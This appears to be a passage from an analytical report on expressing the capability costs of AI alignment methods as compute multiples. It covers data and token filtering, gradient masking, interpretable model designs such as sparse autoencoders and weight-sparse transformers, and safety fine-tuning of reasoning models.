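*C*₀ is the largest class total, and *M* is a constant set at 0.6. If *M* were 1, the gains would multiply, and if it were 0, only the largest class would count. The result was an upward trend of about a factor of 10 a year. Other defensible values of *M* gave factors between 4 and 40.

The total is even more sensitive to *M*. The latest class totals in Lifland and colleagues' document are 169, 161, 45, 44 and 16, which multiply to about 860 million. The formula gives about 1,200 with *M* at 0.3, about 45,000 at 0.6 and about 2.4 million at 0.8. Almost no published evidence favours one of these values of *M* over another, because papers rarely test enhancements both alone and together.

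Other estimates suggest that a factor of 10 a year is high. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate from Anthropic that post-training enhancements add a factor of 3 a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the author's best guess for all improvements in training software, including post-training, is about 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

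Lifland and colleagues presented their forecast as unfinished and concluded that the measure has "serious flaws". It becomes harder to define over long periods, because nobody would scale a model up by several orders of magnitude without changing anything else. They saw some value in compute equivalents for small, local changes, but tentatively advised forecasters to track raw performance instead. The difficulty with large changes affects taxes less than gains, because most of the taxes a developer would accept are small.

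### Turning a gain into a price

A loss is a compute-equivalent gain below 1, but which multiple it gives depends on how the gain is defined. Davidson and colleagues' definition gives the compute slowdown. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the gain as the factor by which the new recipe reduces the compute needed to match the old one, so its reciprocal is the recovery multiple.

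Canale defines an alignment method's capability cost as the capability lost in reaching a fixed safety target, stated either as a drop in scores or as "the training compute the drop is worth". The fixed target matters because capability scores measure the benefit of an enhancement but not that of an alignment intervention. Without it, a developer could make almost any intervention's capability loss look small by applying the intervention weakly.

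Epoch AI points out that a very large compute-equivalent gain may correspond to a pretraining run for which not enough text exists. Losses avoid this problem because the equivalent model is smaller than the real one, so somebody could train it.

A small alignment tax is hard to detect by comparing published models. Google's PaLM family came in sizes of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, all trained on the same amount of text. Comparing pairs of these models would reveal a tax on the largest only if the intervention made it score below the 62-billion-parameter model, which would take a slowdown of about 9 or more. A slowdown of 1.2 would not change the models' order. Fitting a curve through the scores can in principle detect smaller losses, but Epoch AI's estimates for one pair of Claude models ranged from 1 to 100 depending on the test and the thinking budget. Such estimates are precise enough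 to show that reasoning training matters, but not to distinguish a slowdown of 1.2 from no slowdown.

Choosing tests for a tax also differs from choosing them for an enhancement. Someone promoting an enhancement needs only one task on which it does well. A tax may be spread thinly over many tasks, and researchers who propose a safety method have little incentive to look for the one it harms most. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which proposes adding synthetic documents to the pretraining data to make models better aligned, reports a "marginal effect on general capabilities". A small average effect can include a serious loss in one subject. But searching for the worst result would overcorrect, because chance would lower the scores on about half of the tests even if the intervention had no effect, so researchers have to choose the tests before seeing the results.

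A gain on one task does not measure losses on others. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the fine-tuning that produced InstructGPT had a compute-equivalent gain of over 3,900 for following instructions, as judged by human raters, and found no gain on many standard language tests. The same training lowered some scores, but their survey was designed to measure gains, not losses. They also excluded safety and alignment benchmarks as less related to capability. Nobody can subtract a loss in translation, for example, from the 3,900, because following instructions better does not make a model better at translation.

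The method of averaging over tasks also matters. Suppose an intervention has a compute-equivalent gain of 0.8 on one of five kinds of task and no effect on the rest. The rule that Lifland and colleagues applied to WebGPT would give 0.8 × 1/5 = 0.16, a sixfold slowdown, even though four of the five kinds are unaffected. Averaging the logarithms of the gains gives 0.8^(1/5), or about 0.96, which is a slowdown of about 1.05 times. The same correction would reduce the WebGPT estimate from 8 to about 3.3.

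## Controlled training runs: filtering data and isolating knowledge

Researchers can rarely detect a slowdown as small as 1.2 from published scores, but they often can if they train the models themselves. They train a series of baselines of increasing size to get the scaling curve, and a matching series that differs only in the intervention. Any gap between the two series then comes from the intervention or from chance, and repeated runs show how much results vary by chance.

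Several groups have done this for interventions that keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. For example, a developer might want a model that can explain how vaccines work but cannot help anyone make a pathogen. The subject to keep out is called the forget domain, and everything the model should still learn is called the retain domain.

### The slowdown a developer wants and the one it pays for

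An experiment of this kind yields a slowdown for each domain. The intervention is meant to cause a large slowdown on the forget domain, but any slowdown above 1 on the retain domain is an alignment tax. Readers can easily confuse the two because the same formula produces both, and the largest multiples in this literature are for the forget domain. If a model has a slowdown of 1,000 on virology and 1.01 on everything else, the intervention succeeded with an alignment tax of about 1% of training compute.

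The tax on the retain domain and the slowdown on the forget domain are linked, because stricter removal usually takes out more harmless material too. The tax therefore means little without the slowdown that the same removal produced.

### Filtering documents and filtering tokens

The most striking compute multiple comes from Rathi and Radford (2026), *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because the models they could train were too small to have measurable dangerous abilities. Of the subjects they wanted the models to retain, biology was the closest to medicine. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, with the amount of text matched to each model's size.

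The usual method, document filtering, runs a classifier over the training data and discards every document labeled medical. Rathi and Radford compared this with token filtering, which classifies individual tokens. One version, called loss masking, leaves medical tokens in the model's input but doesn't train the model to predict them. The other, called removal, also doesn't train the model to predict them, and it replaces each one in the input with a placeholder.

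Token filtering has an advantage over document filtering because medical text is scattered across documents. By the classifier's count, only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens. The document classifier labelled 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Document filtering therefore discards much harmless text and still leaves medical passages in the documents it keeps. Rathi and Radford compared the two methods on models with 521 million parameters, varying the share of tokens they filtered from 3% to 50%. For any given loss on medical text, token filtering gave a lower loss on biology than document filtering did.

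At 1.8 billion parameters, token removal produced a slowdown of over 7,000-fold on medicine, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. When developers scale model size and data together, compute grows with the square of the parameter count. The model trained with token removal therefore predicted medical text about as well as a baseline with 22 million parameters would, and the model trained on filtered documents about as well as one with 330 million.

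Measuring loss could exaggerate the effect, since loss masking acts directly on the loss. Rathi and Radford therefore also fine-tuned their largest models to answer multiple-choice questions. The models trained on filtered data scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

### What the figure of 7,000 measures

Rathi and Radford plotted the baseline's loss on medical text against compute on logarithmic axes and drew straight lines between the points. They read off the compute at which the baseline would have the same loss as the filtered model, then divided it by the compute they had actually used to train the filtered model. The result is about 1/7,000, and the headline figure is its inverse, the compute slowdown defined earlier.

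The paper describes the graph in two conflicting ways. According to the caption, it shows the compute needed to train on filtered data until the model matches an unfiltered baseline, which would be a recovery multiple. According to the body, it shows the compute needed to train on unfiltered data until the model matches the filtered one, and this is what the formula in the appendix computes.

Rathi and Radford found that loss on medicine falls more slowly with compute when the data is filtered, so the recovery multiple must exceed the slowdown, and at this scale the difference is large. If the filtered exponent were 10% smaller than the baseline's, a slowdown of 7,000 would correspond to a recovery multiple of about 19,000.

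The figure of 7,000 is also less precise than it looks. Training compute rises by a factor of about 900 from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, so a baseline with 1/7,000 of the largest model's compute would be smaller than any model in that range. Rathi and Radford must have either extended the line below the range or used a smaller baseline, such as the 13-million-parameter design in their list of settings. The figure of 30 for document filtering is more reliable because it falls well within the 900-fold range.

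### Relative scaling laws

For their method, Rathi and Radford cite Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, who proposed tracking the ratio between two errors as compute grows. If both errors follow power laws, so does their ratio:

*G*(*F*) = *E*treatment(*F*) / *E*baseline(*F*) = *γF*^Δ*β*

Here *F* is compute, *γ* sets the initial gap, and Δ*β* is the baseline's exponent minus the treatment's. The gap widens with compute if Δ*β* is positive and narrows if it is negative. Held and colleagues trained 255 models, each with 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP, on three datasets, and mostly compared how the same models did on different subjects or dialects. On one dataset, the loss on humanities exam questions was 1.29 times the loss on science and mathematics questions at the lowest compute, but only 1.03 times at the highest. The gap between American and Canadian English also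 narrowed, while the gap between American and Nigerian English widened.

*G* is a ratio of losses at equal compute, whereas a slowdown is a ratio of compute at equal loss. If the baseline's error falls as *F*^(−*β*), the conversion is

*s* = *G*^(1/*β*)

which is the earlier formula for the slowdown with the floor set to zero. In the same dataset, the loss on science and mathematics fell from 2.45 to 1.56 over a hundredfold increase in compute, so *β* was about 0.1. With that exponent, an intervention that raised the loss by 1% would have a slowdown of about 1.1, and one that raised it by 5% a slowdown of about 1.6.

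This conversion works only for two recipes measured on the same text. Some text is inherently harder to predict, so the gap between humanities and science does not correspond to wasted compute. Held and colleagues also advise interpreting the sign of Δ*β* only when it is statistically significant. This is especially relevant to retain domains, where the gaps are small.

### What filtering costs on other subjects

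Rathi and Radford give a precise-sounding figure for the benefit of filtering but not for its harm to other capabilities. They plot the losses on biology papers and on other non-medical text but state no compute multiple for either. Their other evidence suggests that the harm is small. Token filtering slightly lowered multiple-choice scores in biology and had no visible effect in other subjects. On general instructions, the filtered models did very slightly worse in a single run.

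Even with scores like these, the tax could be large enough to matter. If the baseline scored 35% on a four-option test, and its scores followed the S-curve used earlier for such tests, a one-point drop would correspond to a slowdown of 1.27.

Filtering also uses compute, which comparing losses doesn't account for. The final token classifier appears to consist of two networks with 224 million parameters each, one reading forwards and the other backwards. Running both over the training data takes about 2 × 448 million operations per token, compared with 6 × 1.8 billion to train the largest model, so labelling adds about 8% to that model's training compute. The same classifier would add less than 0.1% to the training compute of a model a hundred times larger. A developer cannot save much compute by filtering only the later part of the data, because starting 40% of the way through training made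 filtering about ten times less effective.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, state the tax from document filtering in terms of compute. Their baseline model had 800 million parameters and trained on 16 billion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and code, plus 160 million tokens on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They then trained five models on filtered versions of this data. Four versions each kept one of the special subjects, and the fifth kept none.

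They report a "compute ratio", the fraction of its training that the baseline needed to reach the filtered model's loss. The slowdown is the inverse of this ratio. On the general text, the filtered models had an average ratio of 0.99, a slowdown of 1.01, which would add about $1 million to a $100 million training run. A small tax is expected here because filtering removed at most about 1% of the text.

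Roland and colleagues built their curve from the loss at successive stages of a single baseline run. Partway through training, a model is too large for the data it has seen, and a smaller model trained to completion with the same compute would do better. This has little effect on ratios near 1, but it makes large slowdowns look smaller than they would on a curve drawn through separately trained models.

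The choice of subject matters even more for slowdowns on the forget domain. In a second experiment, Roland and colleagues filtered children's stories by topic and found a forget ratio of 0.78, a slowdown of only 1.3. A story about aliens shares most of its language with other stories, so a model can learn to predict it fairly well without training on any stories about aliens. The difference between this slowdown and the 7,000 for medicine is therefore weak evidence of which filter was better.

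### Putting knowledge where it can be removed

Filtering depends on accurate labels, and a large training set will always contain some mislabelled text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) tests selective gradient masking as an alternative. This method trains the model on all the data but steers the unwanted knowledge into parameters that the developer later deletes.

The developer first reserves a small part of the network for the forget domain. In the main experiment, the reserved part of each layer was one of the 32 attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units, which then process each token. When the model trains on text labelled as forget-domain, the whole network makes the prediction, but only the reserved parameters change. On some of the text that clearly belongs to the retain domain, the developer temporarily sets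 the reserved parameters to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. All other text trains the whole network normally. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero permanently.

The method tolerates missing labels because the reserved parameters specialise early. Unlabelled text from the forget domain then changes mainly those parameters, even though nothing restricts its updates to them. Shilov and colleagues measured this with children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the forget domain. In one run, the rest of the network learned only as much Spanish from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000. This is the same kind of equivalent as effective compute, but measured in training data.

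Shilov and colleagues' main experiment used English Wikipedia, with biology as the forget domain and a model of 254 million parameters. They compared masking with two data filters. The weak filter removed only the biology articles, and the strict filter also removed those on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. They used baselines of four sizes to fit a separate scaling curve for each kind of test text. They report a "compute penalty", the percentage by which the baseline could cut its compute and still match the altered model. A penalty *p* is a slowdown of 1/(1 − *p*), shown here in brackets.

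| Test text | Selective gradient masking | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (culture, geography, history) | 5% (1.05) | −10% (0.91) | −15% (0.87) |
| Subjects close to biology | 38% (1.6) | 7% (1.08) | 67% (3.0) |
| Biology (forget domain) | 99% (100) | 95% (20) | 96% (25) |

Both filters have a negative tax on general knowledge. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the filtered ones spent more of their training on articles about culture, geography and history. The second row shows that the strictly filtered model lost most of what the baseline gained from articles on medicine and chemistry. Strict filtering tripled the compute needed to reach the same performance in these neighbouring sciences. A test of general knowledge alone would miss this loss and make strict filtering look like an improvement.

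Masking removed more biology knowledge than the weak filter but had a larger compute penalty on everything else. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends partly on how much more biology masking removed, which is hard to tell from these figures. A penalty that rounds to 99% could be a slowdown of anywhere from 67-fold to 200-fold. The baselines also cover only a 56-fold range of compute, so estimating a 100-fold slowdown requires extrapolating the curve below the smallest baseline. The estimated taxes on the retain domain are more reliable because they fall well within that range, although Shilov and colleagues give the penalty on general knowledge as 5% in one place and 6% in another.

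### When the developer wants several versions

A developer may want to remove a subject from the public version of a model but keep it for vetted users, such as medical researchers. Selective gradient masking can produce both versions in one run, because the model keeps its reserved parameters until the developer deletes them. However, the full version may also have a tax. With the settings in the table, Shilov and colleagues found an 85% penalty on biology before deletion, a slowdown of 6.7, so vetted users would get a poor biology model. Looser settings cut this penalty to 30%, a slowdown of 1.4, but also weakened the removal. The penalty on biology after deletion fell from 99% to 88%, a slowdown of about 8.

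Roland and colleagues designed their own method for this situation. They add a small module for each special subject to every layer of the network. Text on virology always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the shared parameters (half the time in the experiment with 800 million parameters). The developer can then switch modules on or off to suit each group of users.

In that experiment, the modular model did nearly as well as the baseline on general text. On the children's stories, its compute ratio on the topics that every version kept was 0.94, compared with 0.96 for filtering. These ratios correspond to slowdowns of 1.07 and 1.04, and the margins of error overlap.

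Total training compute differs much more. Filtering takes a separate training run for each version, so five versions take five times as much compute as the baseline, even if each has a slowdown of only 1.01. The modular method produced all five in one run. It increases the active parameters in part of each layer by up to 10%, so running the model takes slightly more compute. Its advantage over filtering also grew when half of the training data had no labels. In that case, the compute ratio on the forget domain was 0.60 for the modular model and 0.85 for filtering, where lower is better.

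### Small models and stand-in subjects

The models in these experiments are much smaller than commercial models. The largest, from Roland and colleagues, had 5 billion parameters and took about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, a hundredth of the compute used for GPT-3. They had the resources for only one run of each model with 2 billion parameters or more. At 5 billion, the modular model did unexpectedly well on virology, which they attribute to a quirk of its settings rather than a real improvement. The effect on the forget domain grew with model size in their experiments and in Rathi and Radford's, but that alone does not show how the tax will change with size.

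The subjects in these experiments are also stand-ins for dangerous material. Biology made up 3.7% of the tokens in the Wikipedia experiment, and Shilov and colleagues expect dangerous material to be rarer in real training data. Removing less text should lower the tax, provided that a classifier can separate the dangerous material from the legitimate science around it. If it cannot, the developer faces the same choice between weak and strict filtering, and researchers in neighbouring fields bear the tax.

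Most measurements stop at the end of pretraining. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models, but reported those results as scores rather than as compute equivalents. Roland and colleagues do not know whether instruction tuning or RLHF would strengthen or weaken the separation between their modules. The compute figures above would not include a tax that appears only after such training.

In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) worked with much larger models that other developers had already pretrained. These were mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router chooses a few for each token. Jin and colleagues added new experts, used selective gradient masking to move hazardous knowledge into them, and then deleted those experts. On Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters, accuracy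 on a test of hazardous biology fell by 48.4 points, while the score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, changed by less than three points.

To convert those three points into compute, we would need a scaling curve for models of the same family. On the S-curve used above, a three-point fall would correspond to a slowdown of 1.6 if the original model scored 85%, and 2.1 if it scored 92%.

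## Controlled measurements: the compute cost of interpretable models

Interpretability research aims to show how a model arrives at its answers, so that people can check, for example, whether it is deceiving them. Methods that make a model more interpretable often make it perform worse, and several groups have expressed this loss as a compute multiple.

### Why readable models perform worse

A model's internal signals, called activations, are lists of numbers that each layer computes and passes to the next. They are hard to interpret because most neurons in language models respond to many unrelated concepts. The leading explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents far more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern across many neurons and letting the patterns overlap. The overlap causes little interference because only a few concepts are relevant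 to any one passage.

Without this packing, when each neuron stands for a single concept, a network needs many more neurons to represent the same concepts. If it isn't made larger, it can represent only some of them.

### Sparse autoencoders and the GPT-4 result

A sparse autoencoder leaves the original model unchanged. It is a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a small number of features from a very long list. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used this version at OpenAI:

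*z* = TopK(*W*enc(*x* − *b*)) and *x̂* = *W*dec*z* + *b*

Here *x* is the model's activations at one layer, and *z* holds a strength for every feature on the list. TopK keeps the *k* largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. The second equation adds up the patterns of the remaining features to give *x̂*, an approximate copy of *x*. Training adjusts the matrices *W*enc and *W*dec and the offset *b* to make the copy as close as possible. After training, a person or another model labels a feature by looking at the passages that activate it. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) describes a feature for phrases about things, especially people, being flawed, but many other features had no clear pattern.

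Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on a layer near the end of GPT-4. To test it, they ran GPT-4 on text, replaced that layer's activations with the autoencoder's copy, and let the later layers finish the prediction. The loss rose because the later layers could no longer use information the copy left out. They calculated that a language model could reach this higher loss with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute, a compute slowdown of 10. On a scaling curve with the exponent of 0.15 used earlier, this corresponds to a reducible loss about 41% higher.

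The figure is now mainly of historical interest. It describes a 2023 model with an autoencoder at a single layer. Tracing a computation through several layers would require several autoencoders, which could lower performance further. OpenAI thought a full map of a frontier model's concepts might take billions or trillions of features.

The slowdown measures how much of GPT-4's performance the features fail to account for. Nobody incurred it as an alignment tax, because OpenAI's customers kept using the original GPT-4. It would become one if a developer deployed the substituted model because they trusted only the part they could interpret.

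### The dispute over "loss recovered"

Researchers had usually scored autoencoders by the share of loss they recover:

loss recovered = 1 − (*L*copy − *L*model) / (*L*zero − *L*model)

*L*model is the original model's loss, *L*copy is the loss with the autoencoder's copy in place, and *L*zero is the loss with that layer's activations set to zero. The GPT-4 autoencoder scored 98.2% by this measure.

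The score is so high because the baseline is a model with zeroed activations, which loses nearly everything it has computed up to that layer. Even a poor copy scores well against that baseline. Suppose the original loss is 2.00 and zeroing raises it to 12.00. A copy that raises the loss to 2.18 then recovers 98.2%, but on a scaling curve with a floor of 1.70 and an exponent of 0.15, the slowdown is about 23. If zeroing had raised the loss only to 7.00, the same 98.2% would mean a loss of 2.09 and a slowdown of about 6, so the slowdown can't be calculated from the percentage alone.

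Gao and colleagues therefore considered the compute comparison more natural. Other critics of the loss-recovered metric also wanted the "compute efficiency hit" reported. Some guessed that most autoencoders of the time reduced a model's performance to that of a model trained with between a tenth and a hundredth of the compute.

Other interpretability researchers doubted that the replacement was practical. Calculating the loss recovered requires only the model and its autoencoder. A compute multiple also requires an accurate baseline curve, which researchers outside the large companies rarely have. The critics answered that smaller models take little compute to train and that many model families already include them. These models allow a rough multiple but don't make the curve precise. Publishing the raw losses is a sensible compromise, since anyone with a better curve can then do the conversion.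 Loss recovered is also adequate for ranking autoencoders on the same layer of the same model, because *L*model and *L*zero are the same for all of them.

Some researchers accepted that the performance loss was large but still considered autoencoders useful. Someone explaining one narrow behaviour may not mind if the features leave out much of the model's information about other subjects. This defence has to be tested for each task, however, because performance on a hard task may fall sharply when even a small part of the computation is missing.

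A small reduction in effective compute does not prove that an autoencoder is useful. Gao and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with infinitely many features could reproduce the activations perfectly using one feature at a time and reveal nothing about their structure. The reduction is informative only alongside a measure of how well people can understand the features.

### Weight-sparse transformers

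An autoencoder approximates a model that nobody designed to be readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), also at OpenAI, trained more readable models from scratch. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights (the parameters that connect neurons) in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept over about the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 remained, which left each neuron with few enough connections for a person to follow.

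The researchers trained the models on Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, they deleted parts of a model until only the smallest circuit that could do the task remained. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, or dense, model with the same pretraining loss. The circuit for quotation marks had nine connections.

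Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute to train and to run than dense models of comparable capability. The researchers hope to build interpretable models as capable as GPT-3. If the penalty stayed in the same range, training such a model would take 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP with GPT-3's training methods, and somewhat less with newer ones.

Part of the penalty comes from hardware, because AI chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers and spend as much time on a zero as on any other number. On Nvidia's H100, the units that multiply blocks perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while the units that could skip the zeros perform about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues tried faster code for sparse matrices, but their training method could not yet use it. They expect sparse models never to match the efficiency of dense ones, because even a purpose-built chip would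 need extra wiring to route individual weights. Leaving multiplications by zero out of the count would presumably give a much lower multiple, at least for running the model, but a developer pays for the chip's time whether or not the numbers are zeros.

It is less clear how the penalty changes with size. When the researchers made a sparse model wider but kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, both its capability and its readability improved. But doubling the width quadruples the size of a typical weight matrix, and present hardware processes the zeros too. This improvement therefore takes more compute and does not imply a lower multiple. The researchers also found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still lists both this limit and the extra compute as current problems.

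The extra compute does make weight-sparse transformers easier to interpret. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of their nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models.

### Cheaper designs from 2026

Restricting activations suits existing chips better than restricting weights. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, did this in small models trained on children's stories. Their main model has 8,192 neurons in each MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, but only the eight most active can fire on any token. It matched the loss of a dense model with an eighth as many neurons. Another language model wrote descriptions of individual neurons and used them to predict when each would fire. Its predictions were right 87% of the time for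 the sparse model and 61% for the dense one, where guessing would give 50%. Korznikov and colleagues report the increase in width, not compute. Eight times as many neurons means four to eight times as much arithmetic in the MLPs, depending on whether the chip skips the inactive neurons in the second half of the calculation.

*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou et al., 2026) reports an "interpretability tax" of 8 to 14 times the compute used to train a dense model. Before every MLP, the paper's ParityTransformer rewrites the activations as a few features, much as an autoencoder would. The MLP receives only these features, so everything it computes depends on them. The chip calculates each feature's pattern from a formula instead of fetching it from memory, which would be slower. To measure the tax, the researchers trained ParityTransformers of two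 sizes, then trained dense models of the same sizes until their losses were within 1% of the ParityTransformers' losses.

| | 205 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens, ParityTransformer | 20 billion | 20 billion |
| Training tokens, dense model | 2.13 billion | 3.0 billion |
| Ratio of tokens | 9.4 | 6.7 |
| Ratio of time per token | 1.47 | 1.22 |
| Slowdown (product of the two ratios) | 14 | 8 |

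The slowdown seems to fall with size, but the choice of baseline may explain most of the drop. The larger dense model was trained on only 3 billion tokens, far too few for its size. According to the Chinchilla scaling law, a smaller dense model trained on more text would have reached the same loss with about 40% less compute. For the 205-million-parameter model, the saving would have been only about 7%. Against these better baselines, the slowdown would be a factor of about 14 or 15 at both sizes.

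The gain in readability is also mixed. Mack and colleagues needed to edit fewer features to change a model's answers than with autoencoders on dense models, but their features scored lower on an automated test of how well descriptions fit them.

The most optimistic claim comes from the company Guide Labs. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) insert a "concept module" just before a model's output layer. The module estimates which of about 33,000 labelled concepts are present. The output layer then bases its prediction on those concepts, on unlabelled concepts the model learns by itself, and on a remainder that neither group captures. The researchers trained models with and without the module over a roughly thousandfold range of compute and concluded that it imposes "a small per-backbone offset on compute-optimal scaling, not a scaling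 tax".

Their results give some reason to think that the slowdown does not grow with scale, but they do not show how large it is. The offset is a difference between the exponents of two scaling curves, not a compute multiple. For ordinary language models, loss scales as compute to the power −0.060 without the module and −0.070 with it. Taken literally, these exponents mean that the slowdown shrinks by a factor of about three over a thousandfold increase in compute, and that the interpretable models eventually overtake the others. Madsen and colleagues instead say that the curve looks steeper because the module accounts for about 89% of the parameters in their smallest models, which raises those models' losses. Fits that include an irreducible loss are just as hard to interpret, because the estimate of that loss drops from 1.86 to 1.19 with the module, although the module cannot make the text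 itself more predictable.

Their largest model, Steerling-8B, took 7.6 × 10²² FLOP to train. Its average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times more compute. Because the compute budgets differ, this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the module. The compute figure also appears to leave out labelling more than a trillion training tokens with concepts. The labelling network has about 600 million parameters, so running it over that much text would add roughly 2% to the figure.

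The module may also need little extra compute because it constrains the model only loosely. In Steerling-8B, the remainder supplies about 12% of the total contribution to predictions, and some of the other 88% comes from concepts without labels. When the researchers removed the remainder in a smaller trial, so that every prediction had to go through the concepts, capability fell so much that they decided to keep the remainder.

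## Benchmark losses from alignment training, restated as multiples

Data filtering and interpretable designs change pretraining itself, so researchers can measure their alignment tax on a loss curve. Most alignment training comes after pretraining, and papers usually report its tax in benchmark points. Converting those points into compute requires scores from smaller models in the same family. A few papers include scores for several model sizes, and in other cases a second paper provides scores for a smaller model.

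### Early gains and losses

Askell and colleagues found that their conversational prompt imposed little alignment tax on large models. They also fine-tuned models to behave without the prompt as they would with it. This fine-tuning worsened word prediction by a similarly small amount and slightly raised the largest model's score on TruthfulQA.

OpenAI's InstructGPT results were much more uneven. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, RLHF made GPT-3 worse at answering questions about a passage, choosing the most likely continuation of a text and translating French into English. But people preferred even the smallest InstructGPT model to the full-size GPT-3, so on human preference the training was worth more than a 100-fold increase in parameters. However, that small model was slightly less truthful than an ordinary GPT-3 model of the same size.

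OpenAI recovered most of the lost points by mixing some pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. This raised the score on a test of continuing a text above GPT-3's, but scores on translation and two question-answering tests remained somewhat below GPT-3's. Training the largest InstructGPT model this way took 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 to pretrain GPT-3. Using more pretraining to recover the lost points would have wasted money.

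### Safety training of reasoning models

Reasoning models have shown much larger losses. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that other researchers had fine-tuned to reason at length. It gave harmful answers to 60% of a set of harmful requests. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 safety examples from either DirectRefusal, where every example has a short, fixed line of thought followed by a refusal, or SafeChain, where the model reasons at length before it answers.

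DirectRefusal cut harmful answers to 0.8%, but the average score on three reasoning tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5%. SafeChain cut harmful answers only to 30.8%, but the average fell less, to 56.3%. Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, argues against assuming this, because the losses depend on how researchers train and test the models.

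To convert these losses into compute, we need the score of a smaller model. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that s1.1-7B scored 39.9% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 58.6% before safety training and 51.5% after SafeChain.

GPQA questions have four options, so the floor is 25%. On the S-curve used earlier, the score's distance above the floor divided by its distance below the ceiling is 0.25 for the smaller model and 0.81 for the larger one. This ratio rises 3.3-fold while the parameter count rises 4.6-fold, which gives an exponent *k* of 0.78. SafeChain lowered the larger model's ratio by a factor of 1.48, so the slowdown is 1.48^(1/0.78), or about 1.7. A straight line through the same two scores, plotted against the logarithm of compute,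 gives 1.8.

This calculation treats compute as proportional to the number of parameters, which is right only if Qwen pretrained both underlying models on the same amount of text. It also assumes that the two papers tested their models the same way, but Xie and colleagues cut answers off at 5,000 tokens, while Huang and colleagues mention no such limit. If the smaller model would have scored 45% under Huang and colleagues' settings, the slope would be shallower and the S-curve would give a slowdown of 2.1.

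### Three sets of results in compute

Two other papers include scores for smaller models. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 safety examples and reported scores for the versions with 0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared safety methods on reasoning models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Qwen models on the output of its R1 model. The methods included STAR-1, a set of examples that reason about a safety policy, and SAVeR², the paper's own form of reinforcement learning.

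The table gives the compute slowdown implied by each loss. Each range covers the estimates from an S-curve and a straight line, both drawn through the untreated model and the next smaller one. For Qwen2.5, the ranges also include estimates from curves drawn through the smallest model. The ranges don't account for chance error in the scores, which would make them wider.

| Training and model | Test | Score before and after | Smaller untreated models | Implied slowdown |
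|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeChain, s1.1-32B | GPQA | 58.6 → 51.5 | 39.9 (7B) | 1.7–1.8 |
| SafeChain, s1.1-32B | MATH500 (mathematics) | 91.6 → 87.4 | 81.4 (7B) | 1.9–2.1 |
| DirectRefusal, s1.1-32B | GPQA | 58.6 → 35.4 | 39.9 (7B) | 6.6–8.0 |
| DirectRefusal, s1.1-32B | MATH500 | 91.6 → 48.8 | 81.4 (7B) | 58–590 |
| Safety fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU (exam questions) | 73.5 → 72.0 | 65.4 (3B), 37.1 (0.5B) | 1.1–1.2 |
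| Safety fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B | IFEval (following instructions) | 64.3 → 57.3 | 54.7 (3B), 22.6 (0.5B) | 1.5–1.9 |
| Safety fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B | SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.3 → 0.8 | 1.5 (3B), 0.7 (0.5B) | 3–13 |
| STAR-1, DeepSeek 7B | Average of five tests | 65.5 → 61.5 | 45.9 (1.5B) | 1.4 |
| SAVeR², DeepSeek 7B | Average of five tests | 65.5 → 64.8 | 45.9 (1.5B) | 1.06 |

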